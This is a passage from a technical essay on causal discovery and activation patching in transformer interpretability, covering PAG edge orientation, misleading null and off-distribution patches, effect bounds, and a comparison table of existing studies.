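If patching X leaves Y unchanged, that one experiment is not enough to conclude that the edge is X ↔ Y, because an arrowhead at X means that no change to X would ever affect Y. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) makes a similar inference, interpreting a near-zero effect on the output to mean that the component is not on a causal path from the corrupted input to the difference in output.

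Suppose Y is active whenever X or another feature, W, is active, and prompts about sport usually activate both X and W. Switching off X doesn't affect Y while W is active. If X is active without W on only one prompt in twenty, patching X will change Y only on that prompt, and the average effect over all twenty could fall below the researcher's threshold even though X is a cause of Y. Patching X and W together would reveal this, as would switching on X in prompts where neither is active.

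A network may also compensate for the patch. *Position* lists "pathway exclusivity" among the assumptions behind activation patching, meaning that the patch doesn't activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant. If a backup circuit takes over when X is missing, Y may stay the same even though X normally drives it. Another listed assumption is that the researcher's metric captures the property of interest. A researcher who measures only the output will miss a change in Y that doesn't reach it.

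A null result justifies an arrowhead only if the researcher has tried a range of values and prompts and has tested likely substitutes. Otherwise, leaving the circle is safer.

### Patches the network would never produce

An effect can also be misleading if the patch puts the network in a state that no prompt would produce. Setting an activation to zero often does this. Before each block, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream consists of two perpendicular parts with lengths 3 and 4, so its total length is 5. After rescaling to length 1, the second part has length 0.8. If a researcher removes the first part, the second has length 1.0 after rescaling. A later feature that depends only on the second part would rise by 25 per cent, and the researcher might conclude that the feature depends on the first part.

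The first part does affect the later feature here, through the rescaling. But the measured effect is as large as it is because the whole component was deleted, and ordinary prompts may never vary the component that much. Replacing the activation with its value on another prompt usually keeps the total length closer to normal, but it can still create an unnatural combination. If X and W nearly always agree, patching X alone creates a mismatch that may never have occurred in training, and the network's response to it may be weak evidence of how the network normally computes Y.

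*The Weight of Silence* (2026) calls a single type of intervention weak evidence because the effect may come from side effects of that corruption. It applies six interventions of increasing severity to the same internal states of a chess model. A tail in a PAG is more convincing if several kinds of replacement produce it. The effect may still depend on the kind of prompt. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that removing a circuit can suppress a behaviour on the test set even though the circuit is brittle on a different distribution of inputs.

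### Effects that need no experiment

Some effects can be calculated from the PAG and the observational data alone. In X o→ Y → Z, the arrow from Y to Z is visible, so

p(z | do(y)) = p(z | y).

Layer order and one missing edge are enough for this, whether the circle at X is a tail or an arrowhead. Such missing edges may be rare in a transformer, because X's contribution usually stays in the residual stream and can affect Z directly. The test may also delete the wrong edge if Y is nearly a copy of X. For example, Z might depend directly on X, but Y might appear to separate X from Z in a small sample. The formula would then predict an effect of Y that doesn't exist, and patching Y would reveal the error.

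*A Characterization of Latent Variable Causal Models Consistent with Observational Data* (Yang, Ejaz and colleagues) surveys general methods for larger graphs. The generalised back-door criterion gives conditions for choosing a set of recorded variables to adjust for, such as genotype in the smoking example. PAG calculus extends the standard rules for calculating the effects of interventions from a single graph to an equivalence class. With both methods, the answer has to hold for every graph in the class. Venkateswaran and Perković warn that effects often cannot be identified in this setting.

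The effect of X on Y in the same graph is an example. It is zero under one explanation but not under the other, which also allows confounding of any strength. The data still limit how often Y could be active if a researcher switched X on for every prompt. Suppose X is already active on 20 per cent of prompts, and Y is active on 75 per cent of those. Switching X on everywhere would change nothing on these prompts, so Y would be active on at least 15 per cent of all prompts. On the other 80 per cent, Y might be active always or never, so the total could be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. One round of patching would narrow this range far more than any amount of observational data.

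Yang, Ejaz and colleagues compute such bounds for more complicated questions, including counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. They train a neural model that must fit both the data and the PAG, then search for the lowest and highest answers it can produce. They have tested this on simulations with the correct PAG supplied. The model needs a separate noise variable for every group of variables that might share a hidden cause, or 11 in their four-variable example. It would need 1,023 for the ten features that shared a topic, with all 45 edges present.

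### The cases compared

No study has yet built a PAG over internal activations and patched its edges. The table compares existing studies by their variables, their treatment of hidden causes and the interventions they used as a check.

| Case | Variables | Source of the independences | Hidden causes allowed? | Check by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (Sani and colleagues) | Annotated image features and the predicted label | Tests across images | Yes | None for the real classifiers; proposed edited X-rays |
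| ABCD on BERT | Tokens of one input | One attention matrix, with a sample size the analyst chooses | Yes | Only indirectly, through CLEANN |
| CLEANN explanations | Input tokens and the prediction | One attention matrix | Yes | Removes tokens and reruns the network, which confirms the explaining set but not the edges |
| GPT models for Othello and chess | Moves of one game | One attention matrix per head | Yes, but the published equation omits the dependence they create | Switches off whole heads in the Othello network, not edges |
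| CircuitLasso (Yin and colleagues) | Network components or SAE features | None; regression across prompts | No | Removes features from GPT-2, but removes edges only from the regression |
| Causal Concept Graphs | SAE features from one layer | None; a linear model with a penalty for cycles | No | Only inside the fitted equations |
| Counterfactual chains | Concepts an LLM finds in a text, and its prediction | Tests on original and rewritten texts, pooled together | By the algorithm, but the graphs don't mark them | Rewrites the texts, but doesn't tell the algorithm which concept changed |
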